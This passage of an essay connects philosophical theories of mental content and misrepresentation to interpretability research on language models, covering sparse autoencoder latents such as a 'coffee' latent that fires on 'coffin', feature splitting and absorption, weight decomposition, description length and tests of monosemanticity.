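Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) is the best-known defence of a different approach, which ties content to function. A column of mercury responds to air pressure as well as temperature, but in a thermometer its function is to show temperature, so a reading changed by pressure is wrong. A thermometer gets this function from its makers, and parts of an animal can get functions from natural selection. The encyclopedia imagines rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit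 freeze. If these neurons spread because they helped rabbits avoid dogs, their function is to detect dogs, and firing at a fox is an error.

Fodor's usual counterexample is a frog that snaps at flies and will also snap at small metal pellets. If its ancestors' ponds contained flies and no pellets, then a frog with a detector of flies would have caught the same meals as one with a detector of "flies or pellets", so selection could not have favoured one detector over the other. Millikan and others answer that we should look at what explains the animal's success. Rabbits benefited from avoiding dogs, and things that merely look like dogs don't eat rabbits. Critics reply that by this standard the rabbit's neurons might mean "predator", since dogs were worth avoiding because they were predators.

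Evolution also seems unlikely to have shaped individual representations of cars or film stars. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of earlier accounts, which makes it easier to apply to language models. Shea allows functions to come from learning from feedback as well as from evolution. But the frog problem remains, because a history of learning, like a history of selection, can fit two descriptions.

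### A coffee latent that fires on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, provide a real case for testing these theories. They examined whether sparse autoencoder latents behave as their descriptions suggest. They used ready-made autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, for all 32 layers of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Another model, o4-mini, had written the descriptions from text that activated each latent. Ronge and colleagues ran short passages through Llama to see where chosen latents fired, and they steered it by strengthening or suppressing a latent's direction.

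More than 150 latents had "coffee" in their descriptions. One in layer 18 behaved much as expected, firing on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" and also on coffee terms in German and Japanese. But a latent in layer 29, which o4-mini had described as "references to coffee", fired on the token "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffins". Another latent, supposedly for Morocco, also fired on words like "morning" and "morsel". Steering affected the unexpected words as well:

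| Description of latent | Prompt | Without steering | Coefficient | With steering |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| References to coffee | "...at the funeral, five people lowered the" | coffin | −20 | casket |
| References to coffee | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | 10 | coffee |
| Morocco and related concepts | "A country in North Africa is called" | Algeria | 10 | Morocco |
| Morocco and related concepts | "My day starts" | with a cup of coffee | 15 | in the morning |

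Ronge and colleagues conclude that these latents stand for the character sequences "coff" and "mor". If so, the description of the coffee latent is wrong, but the latent itself neither makes an error when it fires on "coffin" nor means "coffee or coffin".

The paper's main text implies that the latent fires on the ordinary word "coffee", but an appendix reports that it didn't fire on the coffee terms in a passage about a café. The appendix explains that "coffee" is a single token in Llama's tokenizer, separate from "coff". If the appendix is right, the latent misses most references to coffee, so "references to coffee" would be a poor description of it even if it never fired on "coffin".

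When steering strengthened the latent, the model wrote "coffee", which is odd for a pure detector of the token "coff". Layer 29 is close to the output, so the latent may have more to do with predicting the next word than with detecting "coff", and the rest of the sentence may determine whether that word is "coffee" or "coffins". Similarly, the John neuron made the model more likely to write one name in unrelated contexts.

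This evidence is thin. The change from "coffin" to "casket" comes from a single funeral prompt. The appendix also describes the coefficient as multiplying the latent's direction, which would change the activations even where the latent was silent. In that case, the result would show that the direction can affect the choice of "coffin", but not that the latent normally does. Ronge and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so we can't estimate from this study how common such latents are.

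### What does "coff" mean?

Dretske's theory is easier to apply to this latent than to a person, because a network's training has a definite end. Llama's training text must have included the word "coffin" many times. If the model already responded to "coff" in both kinds of word during training, then the learning period covered "coffin", and firing on it now is not an error. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would show when each response appeared. A response to "coffin" that appeared only after training would be a better candidate for an error, though Fodor would still ask what would have happened if the same input had come up earlier.

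To apply asymmetric dependence, we could edit the model so that "coffeeshop" no longer activates the latent and check whether "coffin" still does, then try the reverse. If removing the response to "coffeeshop" also removed the response to "coffin", but not the other way round, the theory would count coffins as errors. More likely, both responses would disappear together because both pass through the token "coff", which would be the jade problem again.

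But we could also change how the model splits text, so that "coffin" became a single token. The word would probably stop activating the latent, while "coff" still did. The link with "coff" would then be the basic one, just as the link with the retinal image was. Although that conclusion is wrong for someone thinking about horses, it may be right for a latent in a language model. The word "coffee" already provides a test of this kind, because it has its own token. If the appendix is right, it doesn't activate the latent.

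On a function-based theory, whether the latent makes an error depends on what its response contributed to the model's success. Researchers could remove the latent's direction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text containing "coffeeshop", "coffin" and other words with the same token. If predictions got worse only on the coffeeshop text, the response to coffins would look like an error, or at least a side effect. If they got worse on the coffin text too, "coff" would better describe what the direction is for. Ideally, researchers would run this test on copies of the model saved during training, because the function depends on why training kept the response, and the response may have different effects now.

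Another difficulty is that the latent isn't part of Llama. By the standard of the autoencoder's training, the latent succeeds whenever it helps reconstruct Llama's activations, whether the text is about coffee or funerals. If we want to know what Llama represents, we need to know how the corresponding direction in Llama developed and how Llama uses it. Otherwise, we might attribute the autoencoder's mistake to Llama.

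### What a training record can and can't settle

Biologists have to reconstruct why an ancient frog's neurons were useful, but a network's developers can keep its training data, copies of its weights and the exact formula for its training loss. They can answer Fodor's question about what the teacher would have corrected by giving an early copy of the network a new example and calculating the loss.

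This calculation doesn't need to refer to anyone's intentions, although people chose the loss and often the labels. Training can reward responses that those people didn't intend. If the labellers mistook some dark cows in the photographs for horses, training rewarded the network for calling those cows horses. A theory based on the actual training would then have to count "horse" as the right response to at least those cows.

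The record is most useful for a network's outputs. Training compares a classifier's "horse" output directly with the label, so if the output is high for a correctly labelled cow, that is clearly an error. A unit in the middle of the network has no label of its own. Suppose that two units, u and v, add up to a score that should be 3, and that the loss is:

(u + v − 3)²

If u is 4 and v is 1, the score is 5 and the loss is 4. Training calculates how quickly the loss changes with each unit, which is 2(u + v − 3) = 4 for both. So a small decrease in u reduces the loss as much as the same decrease in v, and we can't tell from the calculation that one of them was right and the other wrong.

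The loss is also zero if u is 2 and v is 1, or if u is 5 and v is −2. In the second case, u would give far too high a score by itself, but v corrects it. We can't call u's activation an error just because it would be one in a network without v. Cohen mentions that functions in animals may similarly belong to whole cognitive systems and not to individual signals.

Even a complete record of training may not show when a unit acquired its content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that function-based theories explain content in a system already organised to use it, but not how that organisation first arises. A network typically starts training with random weights, when none of its units has a function. We could follow the weights through every later step and still not find one at which the network began to represent "coff".

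Looking at how later layers use a unit doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that almost matches an algorithm for judging whether two shapes are the same, but wrongly treats one pair of different shapes as the same. Strictly speaking, the network perfectly follows a slightly different algorithm. Calling this an error, as we naturally would, requires a reason to judge the network by the first algorithm, such as the task it was trained for. Otherwise, we could describe the network as detecting "the same, or this particular pair" instead of "the same", and there would be no error.

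### Perhaps there is no single answer

Recent philosophical work on AI mostly treats these theories as sources of evidence to combine. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), distinguishes conditions based on information, such as what causes a state, from conditions based on use. Researchers who intervene on a unit to see what changes rely on the second kind. According to Chalmers, philosophers widely believe that neither kind can give a complete theory of content. Williams and colleagues focus more on how the theories can guide experiments. They cite Harding, who used the theories to recommend probes and interventions, and they suggest also checking whether a model's activity shares structure with what it represents.

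Harding also requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. Chalmers regards this as a test for a theory of content, not as something that determines the content. This seems right, because requiring that the coffee latent be able to misrepresent doesn't settle whether it does so when it fires on coffins.

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that small repairs to the existing theories will be enough. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan notes that the relations these theories use hold equally well for strange alternatives. Any such relation between a thought and cows also holds between that thought and undetached parts of cows, because cows and their undetached parts are always present together.

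One response is to accept that a unit's content can be indeterminate, so that there is sometimes no fact about whether it represents "A" or "A or B". Indeterminate content differs from disjunctive content. A unit that means "horse or dark cow" is correct when it fires on a dark cow, but there is no fact about whether the same firing is correct for a unit whose content is indeterminate between "horse" and "horse or dark cow".

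In a network trained only on daylight photographs, it could be unclear whether a unit represents "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow". Both descriptions applied to exactly the same training images, so nothing in training pushed later layers to treat them differently. Even knowing every weight and training example might not settle which one the unit represents. Further training could make the content more definite if it included dimly lit cows and penalised the network for treating them as horses.

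Even when a latent's meaning is indeterminate, we can rule out some interpretations. If the latent in layer 29 really doesn't fire on the ordinary word "coffee", we can reject "references to coffee" while leaving open whether it represents the token "coff" or the start of certain words. Whichever of these theories is right, someone who used this latent to find text about coffee would get false alarms from funeral notices. Those would be errors for that person's purpose, even if the latent was doing what training had shaped the model to do.

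## How finely should features be divided?

We could say that the latent from layer 29 responds to the token "coff", or that it responds to "coffeeshop", "coffin" or any other word containing that token. Only the second description needs an "or", because it divides the inputs more finely. We can divide any feature that covers more than one case in this way, as with red and its shades. We can split "dog head" into "left-facing dog head or right-facing dog head", then split each of those by breed, and continue until every item on the list is a single photograph. So whether a feature looks disjunctive depends partly on the grain of the description, meaning how finely it divides the inputs.

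### Shades of red and arbitrary unions

Some coarse features still seem to be one thing, while others seem to be several things under one label. A red egg is red and also egg-shaped, and we could change its shape while keeping its colour. Scarlet, a determinate of red, is more specific than red without adding any property separate from colour. The shades of red differ only in colour and together fill one continuous region of the range of colours, while "scarlet or turquoise" covers two regions with many other colours between them.

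Intermediate cases can help us distinguish a coarse but unified property from an arbitrary union. A unit for red should respond to the shades between scarlet and crimson, whereas a unit for "scarlet or turquoise" should not respond to most of the colours between those two. With a dog-head unit, we could turn the head gradually from left to right and see whether the unit keeps responding. We could not do the same between a dog's head and the front of a car, because no ordinary series of photographs connects them.

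Even when a property is unified, we have to decide how finely to divide it. In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and now pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo argues that the pigeon pecks because the thing is red, not because it is scarlet, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one. By the same reasoning, if every shade of red has the same effects on a network's later neurons, dividing red into shades explains nothing more. But if one output depends on whether something is scarlet, anyone studying that output needs the finer division.

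We can use Yablo's reasoning to decide when to stop dividing a feature, but not whether its cases belong together. If a pigeon learned to peck at scarlet things and turquoise things, for example, "scarlet or turquoise" would be the right level of detail for explaining its behaviour.

### Red eggs and blue cubes

An example that interpretability researchers have discussed online shows how one network can fit descriptions at several grains. Suppose a network has to say whether a picture shows a red egg, a red cube, a blue egg or a blue cube, and we have 20 pictures. One layer has a value r, which is 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones, and a value c, which is 1 for cubes and −1 for eggs. We can describe this layer in three ways:

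| Description | Number of features | Features needed for each picture |
|---|---:|---:|
| Properties (colour and shape) | 2 | 2 |
| Kinds of object | 4 | 1 |
| Individual pictures | 20 | 1 |

All three are accurate for the 20 pictures, and whether a feature needs an "or" depends on what we treat as basic. If the kinds of object are basic, red is "red egg or red cube". Red needs no "or" if colour and shape are basic, and a red egg is then a combination of two features.

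The researcher who proposed the example places these descriptions on a range from memorised cases, through case analysis, to the variables the network computes with. Each can be the right choice. A network probably has to memorise celebrities' birthdays one by one, so a separate feature for each is reasonable. Case analysis works like software testing, where testers divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each. If a network behaves the same way for all red eggs, we don't have to test every one.

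The descriptions differ in what they predict. If colour is one of the network's variables, changing r from −1 to 1 should turn a blue egg into a red egg and a blue cube into a red cube. A list of four kinds doesn't imply that one change will do both, and a list of 20 pictures implies nothing about a 21st. So the coarser description is more likely to be wrong, but more informative if it is right.

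The layer can also help us tell unified properties from arbitrary unions. We can join two of the four kinds with "or" in six ways. Four of these combinations are equivalent to red, blue, egg and cube, and a later neuron can pick out each of them with a weighted sum and a threshold. For example, r is above 0 only for red objects. The other two are "red egg or blue cube" and "red cube or blue egg". A weighted sum of r and c with a threshold can't pick out either of these, for the same reason that it can't compute XOR.

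However, this depends on the layer containing nothing else. Suppose the blue eggs are slightly furry, and a third value, f, is 0.5 for them and 0 for everything else. Then consider this sum:

1 − r − c − 8f

It is 1 for red eggs and blue cubes, and −1 for red cubes and blue eggs, so a weighted sum can now pick out an arbitrary union. But the sum has to weight fur eight times as heavily as colour or shape, so a little noise in f could easily spoil the result. Later layers can therefore use some groupings more readily than others.

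### Larger dictionaries split features

The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary partly determines how finely it divides features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that one latent for San Francisco in its smallest dictionary became two in a larger one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three. One fired on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ordinary text.

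The training objective can favour splitting even when the data has no finer categories, so finding eleven San Francisco features with a larger dictionary doesn't show that the network itself has eleven, or that the small dictionary was too coarse to separate them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Makelov and colleagues with artificial data generated from just two clusters of points. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents scored better than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalties for using many latents at once, because the extra latents described the scatter within each cluster more accurately.

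Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2. The autoencoder spread a single binary fact about a name's position over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have different roles in the model, and we would need such evidence before calling them ten features.

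Splitting is also weak evidence that a network lacks the broader category. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so splitting doesn't show that networks fail to encode them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The dictionary may then have no latent for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that category.

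Another reason for caution is that training doesn't limit how similar two latents can be. Ronge and colleagues point out that several latents can each be easy to interpret without being clearly distinct from one another. This may be why so many latents in their Llama autoencoders had "coffee" in their descriptions.

### A category with exceptions

When a feature splits into several latents, we can still put them back together. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". They didn't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and whether one or two is better depends on the purpose. They were more worried about a related effect they called feature absorption.

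In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with "S". It fired on most of them but not on "short". A second latent, which fired on variants of the word "short", represented the first letter instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed the second latent, the model's score for the correct first letter fell sharply compared with its scores for other letters. No other latent had nearly as large an effect. After they took out only the part of the second latent's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", removing the rest of the latent no longer had much effect.

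The cause is the penalty for using many latents. Let w₁ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and w₂ its direction for "short". The activations for "snake" then contain w₁, while those for "short" contain w₁ + w₂. An autoencoder can reconstruct both words exactly in two ways:

| | Latents active on "snake" | Latents active on "short" | Total activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Without absorption | w₁ | w₁ and w₂ | 2 |
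| With absorption | w₁ | w₁ + w₂, as one latent | 1 |

Many autoencoders require every latent's direction to have length 1. The combined latent then has to fire at √2, about 1.41, which is still less than 2, so the sparsity penalty is still lower if the first latent does not fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

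The first latent now represents "starts with S, except 'short'", and probably except some other words too. This is an odd category, like "grue", and a researcher who looked only at the words that activate the latent most strongly would miss the exceptions. But the oddity seems to come from the autoencoder rather than Gemma, because researchers using a linear probe found a single direction for words starting with "S" that also worked for "short". If we describe Gemma in terms of latents, we have to say that either the first latent or the "short" latent carries "starts with S". That looks like disjunctive realisation, but it is a product of the autoencoder.

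Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their highest average rates were about 35%, according to Shi and colleagues. These figures depend on thresholds the researchers chose by hand, and they cover only the first letters of words. But the measure counts a case only if the main latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates, so Chanin and colleagues think it underestimates the problem.

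### Is there a right size of dictionary?

If larger dictionaries only divided the same features more finely, we could treat dictionary size like a microscope's magnification. Leask and colleagues tested the more ambitious idea that some dictionary might contain canonical units. They define these as unique (there is only one such set), complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller parts).

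To test whether smaller dictionaries were complete, they moved latents into them from larger dictionaries for GPT-2. Some latents made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, but others improved it. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. So the smaller dictionary lacked some information entirely, as well as describing some more coarsely.

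To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four items from a new dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein became a mixture of items, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

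They suggest that combinations appear because they are sparser than their parts. If pictures come in three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The eggs and cubes have two colours and two shapes, which make four parts and four combinations, so using combinations would be sparser without requiring a larger dictionary.

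The Einstein result is weaker evidence than it looks. The new dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from Planck has to come from other items or from the 45% that the dictionary didn't account for. Shi and colleagues add that the test took apart the latents' directions without checking how the parts affect the model. Two directions can share a component because they stand for similar things, such as scarlet and crimson, even if neither is built from parts that the network uses.

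Still, dictionaries of different sizes don't seem to be converging on one list of features. Random variation in training doesn't fully explain this, since 94% of the latents in one dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in another of the same size trained from a different random start. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible advice for detecting or steering something, but it doesn't help determine whether the model has one San Francisco feature or eleven.

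### Dividing the weights instead

Latents describe activations, which are the results of a computation. We could instead try to divide the weights that perform the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents VPD, the method whose results Linsefors cited against superposition in neurons, and applies it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

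VPD rewrites each of the model's weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads the activations along one direction and writes the result along another. For every token, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. Training rewards VPD for needing few pieces, but also requires the model to give nearly the same output when the other pieces are wholly or partly removed, in any combination. Some combinations are random, and an algorithm chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

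This requirement is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose one part of the weights adds 3 to some value whenever the input is red. We could replace it with two pieces that each add 3 for anything red, and say that the model needs one for scarlet and the other for crimson. Keeping only the scarlet piece for a scarlet input would give the right answer. But VPD also tests the model with the supposedly unneeded crimson piece left in, which adds 6 instead of 3. If each piece added 1.5, the model would need both for every shade, so splitting would save nothing.

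For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders on the same model. These are like sparse autoencoders, but they learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. For each method, they trained a small version and a large version about eight times the size. They counted two parts as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In the small transcoder, which had about 4,000 latents per layer, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the large transcoder, which had about 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7%.

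The 2.7% could be low because VPD's pieces rarely match at all. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several times with different random starts, the average similarity between a piece's output direction and its closest match in another run was only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders. A piece with no match above 0.5 can't have two, so a method that found quite different pieces every time would also score well on this test.

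The 57.0% could also overstate how much the transcoders split features. The comparison uses only output directions, so two latents can match the same latent in the smaller transcoder even if they detect different things. The neuron described earlier added "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel. A larger transcoder might use a separate latent for each case, and both would match the original, even if the model treats the two cases differently.

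Better evidence comes from counting the parts each method uses. As Bushnaq and colleagues made more parts available to VPD, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. So VPD seems to stop dividing the network into finer parts at some point, at least in this small model.

A stable number of pieces isn't necessarily the right number, though. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some of their decompositions contained pieces that did two unrelated things, so they added a penalty to discourage this. Their finished decomposition tolerated moderately harmful combinations of removals, but a longer search found combinations that completely changed the model's output. They doubt that there has to be a single correct decomposition.

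Even a perfect division of the weights would show only how many mechanisms there are. In InceptionV1, a method like VPD might correctly find one set of weights for left-facing dog heads and another for right-facing ones, but we would still have to decide whether to count one feature, "dog head", or two.

### The cheapest description

Another way to choose how finely to divide features is to look for the shortest description that is still accurate. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this idea to sparse autoencoders. To send a model's activations to someone who already has the dictionary, we would have to send the index of each active latent and how strongly it fires. The description length is the length of this message in bits.

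A layer of GPT-2 has 768 activations, so sending them at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits per token. A sparse autoencoder reduced this to 1,405. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would be active at a time, but GPT-2 has 50,257 different tokens, so identifying that entry would take 128 × log₂(50,257), or about 2,000 bits. Very fine descriptions can therefore take more bits than moderately fine ones, even though they use fewer entries at a time.

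We can use the same idea to decide whether "A or B" should be one entry or two. Bushnaq and colleagues have a rule for grouping the pieces that VPD finds. Each time the model needs an entry, the rule counts log₂(k) bits to identify it among the k entries, plus a fixed amount for every piece inside it, because someone has to examine them all. The model needs an entry whenever it needs any piece inside it, so merging A and B produces the entry "A or B".

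Suppose there are 1,024 entries, so naming one costs 10 bits, and each piece costs another 5. The model needs A 100 times and B 100 times. As separate entries, they cost 200 × 15 = 3,000 bits. A merged entry contains two pieces, so it costs 20 bits each time, but the model needs it less often if A and B overlap:

| Times the model needs both | Times it needs "A or B" | Cost of two entries | Cost of one entry |
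|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 200 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 150 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 120 | 3,000 | 2,400 |

(This ignores the tiny saving from having 1,023 entries instead of 1,024.) On these figures, merging helps only if the model needs A and B together more than half the time. So the rule tends to merge things that occur together, such as whiskers and pointed ears. It separates mutually exclusive alternatives, such as scarlet and crimson or left-facing and right-facing heads, even though those disjunctions seemed the most likely to be single features.

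The result changes if a single piece of the weights detects red of any shade. An entry for red then takes 200 × 15 = 3,000 bits, the same as separate entries for scarlet and crimson, and we have one less entry to define. Combining scarlet and turquoise has no such advantage unless the network has a single piece that detects both. Minimising description length can therefore lead us to choose unified properties over arbitrary unions. This works only if we start with the right pieces, because someone who took "grue" and "bleen" as basic would need a longer description for "green" than for "grue".

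The shortest code may also combine things that the network keeps separate. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies artificial data made from known concepts. Suppose an input contains three concepts and the autoencoder can use only two latents. If each latent stands for one concept, the reconstruction must leave one out. But if two of the concepts usually occur together, one latent can stand for the pair, and the reconstruction can include all three. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that whenever the best autoencoder of this kind mixes concepts, one that keeps them separate must use more latents to be as accurate.

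Shi and colleagues caution that networks sometimes merge features that occur together. A merged latent may then correctly describe the network even though it doesn't match the concepts that produced the data. We can't tell from the length of the code whether the network itself merged the features.

A more basic objection is that the shortest code depends on the inputs we choose. The three rows in the table above could describe the same network on three collections of photographs. If A and B are whiskers and pointed ears, the code might be shorter with one entry for a collection full of cats, but with two entries for a collection with plenty of seals and foxes. The network's weights and what it does with whiskers and ears would be the same in both cases.

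Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the network's computation, including how the pieces interact when they pass through nonlinear functions such as the ReLU. They also acknowledge that the length of a description of the weights is only a stand-in for the length of that description, and that they know of no general way to measure how simple a piece of a computation is.

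## Which tests should decide what counts as one feature?

Researchers use several standards besides description length to decide whether they have found a single feature, and two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement disappears once we notice that these standards serve different purposes. Of the five criteria it lists, only two define what it is for a unit to have a single meaning. The others either give inconclusive evidence of a single meaning or describe units that people find easy to understand.

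### Evidence and definition

The tests of coherent inputs and reliable detection both concern what makes a unit fire. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies a coherence score that compares the inputs in a dataset two at a time, and turns it into a training objective. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues) measures how clearly a unit's activations differ between concepts. Such scores are useful evidence, but they can't distinguish the alarm network from the sorting network, because neuron n1 responds identically in both.

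A short description seems to be mainly a convenience for people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses features that people may never be able to see or grasp intuitively, and suggests that explanations using them probably wouldn't give us a satisfying feeling of understanding. Such a property could still be one feature of a network.

A unit counts as one feature if it corresponds to a single variable that makes a causal difference in the model's computation, and if splitting it further wouldn't improve the explanation at the chosen grain. A unit with an "or" in its description can meet both criteria. In the alarm network, n1 corresponds to the variable "dog or car", and dividing that variable into dogs and cars wouldn't help explain the alarm.

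The requirement of a single variable is weaker than it looks, because we can count variables in different ways. We could describe the sorting network as first counting how many of the two things are in the image, then subtracting 1 if there is a dog. Then n1 is a single variable, the count. We could also combine "dog" and "car" into one variable with four values: neither, dog, car and both. We can't always determine which variables to use by experimenting on the network. For example, the tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied passed intervention tests for two different algorithms.

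So the requirement about splitting has to decide most cases, and its result depends on the grain. If researchers may choose a grain at which dogs and cars don't differ, almost any mixture will pass. They can prevent this by naming the output they want to explain before choosing the grain. "Dog or car" is then fine enough for the alarm but too coarse for the sorting network's dog output. Researchers can then use the definition to judge whether a unit is monosemantic for a particular output, but not whether it is monosemantic in general.

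### Judging a whole dictionary

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ask what an entire dictionary of latents should be like. Their ideal is a set of "atomic interpretable units", which researchers can use in explanations without dividing them further. It has five requirements:

- No two latents represent the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- No latent mixes unrelated concepts.
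- No latent goes unused.
- Only a few latents are active on any one input.

The last requirement exists because nobody could follow an explanation with a thousand parts. The other four amount to a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. A dictionary with too few latents must omit or mix concepts, and one with too many must contain duplicate or unused latents. But we need a list of concepts before we can say how many latents are too few or too many, so we can't use these requirements to decide whether San Francisco is one concept or eleven.

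To check for mixing, Zhang and Wang had a language model describe a latent. A model then used the description to rank three new passages, which activated the latent weakly, moderately and strongly. Because all three passages activate the latent, this avoids a flaw in simpler tests that use random text. Suppose a latent fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of the text. A random sample will probably contain neither, so the description "mentions of Socrates" will score perfectly even though it leaves out Los Angeles, because it correctly implies that the latent never fires on that sample.

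Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders. For the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation, the ranking was completely right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest and about 17% for guessing. The gap between the two groups is small, but it appeared in 65.2% of the autoencoders, so the latents researchers rely on most are, if anything, slightly harder to describe. They also had more near-duplicates.

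The ranking test can show that the description "mentions of Socrates" is incomplete, but "Socrates or Los Angeles" would pass this and other tests of descriptions.

Zhang and Wang found a more informative pair of latents in an autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessive words such as "whose". In the researchers' sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Zhang and Wang then added each latent's direction to 18 prompts at places where neither latent was active. The two directions changed the model's output in almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.943 between the changes.

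The two latents respond to different kinds of word, but their effects make them look like one feature that the autoencoder has split, so that its vehicle is "this latent or that one". Zhang and Wang call this sharding. We should expect some similarity in effects, because the latents' own directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. All the prompts also came from one family, so the latents might have different effects on other prompts.

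### Six claims about a feature

People who favour different tests may simply be making different claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The activations contain information about the feature | Some method predicts the feature better with the activations than without them |
| L2 | The information is accessible | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value accurately |
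| L3 | Researchers have identified the feature's direction | They recover the direction itself from the activations, apart from order, sign and scale |
| L4 | A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces them |
| L5 | The model uses the feature | Removing or strengthening it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6 | The explanation is faithful to the mechanism | It predicts the results of changes that researchers did not use to construct it |

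How accessible a feature is depends on the decoder. In the network that stores two features in one number, h = x − y, if each feature is present in 5% of inputs, a decoder with a ReLU accounts for about 95% of the variation in each feature, while the best linear decoder accounts for only 50%. So a linear probe can do badly even when the activations contain the information.

"Dog or car" can reach L1 and L2 even when only a probe combines the two, so reaching them is no evidence that the disjunction is one feature. L4 doesn't help much either, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly while merging "starts with S" into its latent for "short".

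L5 requires an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) illustrates the gap between L2 and L5 with a language model that judged 800 statements under a deceptive prompt. Removing 16 latents that aligned with a probe and were also tied to the model's behaviour changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only four from "false" to "true". Removing latents that aligned only with the probe had less effect. Removing the 16 latents did not make the answers more accurate, so they did not simply control whether the model was honest. An intervention can show that a model uses certain latents without showing what they represent.

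Joshi and colleagues use a similar three-step scale: what occurs together, what changes when we intervene, and what would have happened on a particular input if we had intervened differently. They treat whether a result carries over to new inputs as a separate question. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse the harmful requests that researchers tested, the same change may still fail on a new attempt to get around the model's safeguards.

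### Projectibility as an experiment

Whether results carry over is also what Kim's example of jade was about, since a million green pieces of jadeite tell us little about nephrite. We could turn this into an experiment on a unit that responds to two kinds of input, A and B:

1. Decide what counts as A and B before looking at any effects.
2. Change the unit's activation on inputs of kind A, and record what happens in later layers and in the output.
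3. Use only those results to predict what the same change will do on inputs of kind B.
4. Make the change on inputs of kind B and measure how wrong the predictions were.

The alarm and sorting networks show how this could work. Suppose we set n1 to 0, and the sorting network passes its car output through a ReLU:

| Network | Image | Normal output | Output with n1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Dog | Alarm on | Alarm off |
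| Alarm | Car | Alarm on | Alarm off |
| Sorting | Dog | "Dog" | "Dog" |
| Sorting | Car | "Car" | Neither |

In the alarm network, someone who had experimented only on dog images would correctly predict what happens with car images. In the sorting network, the same person would wrongly predict that setting n1 to 0 makes no difference for car images. But the result depends on what we measure. A prediction about the sorting network's car score before the ReLU would succeed, because that score falls by 1 for both images.

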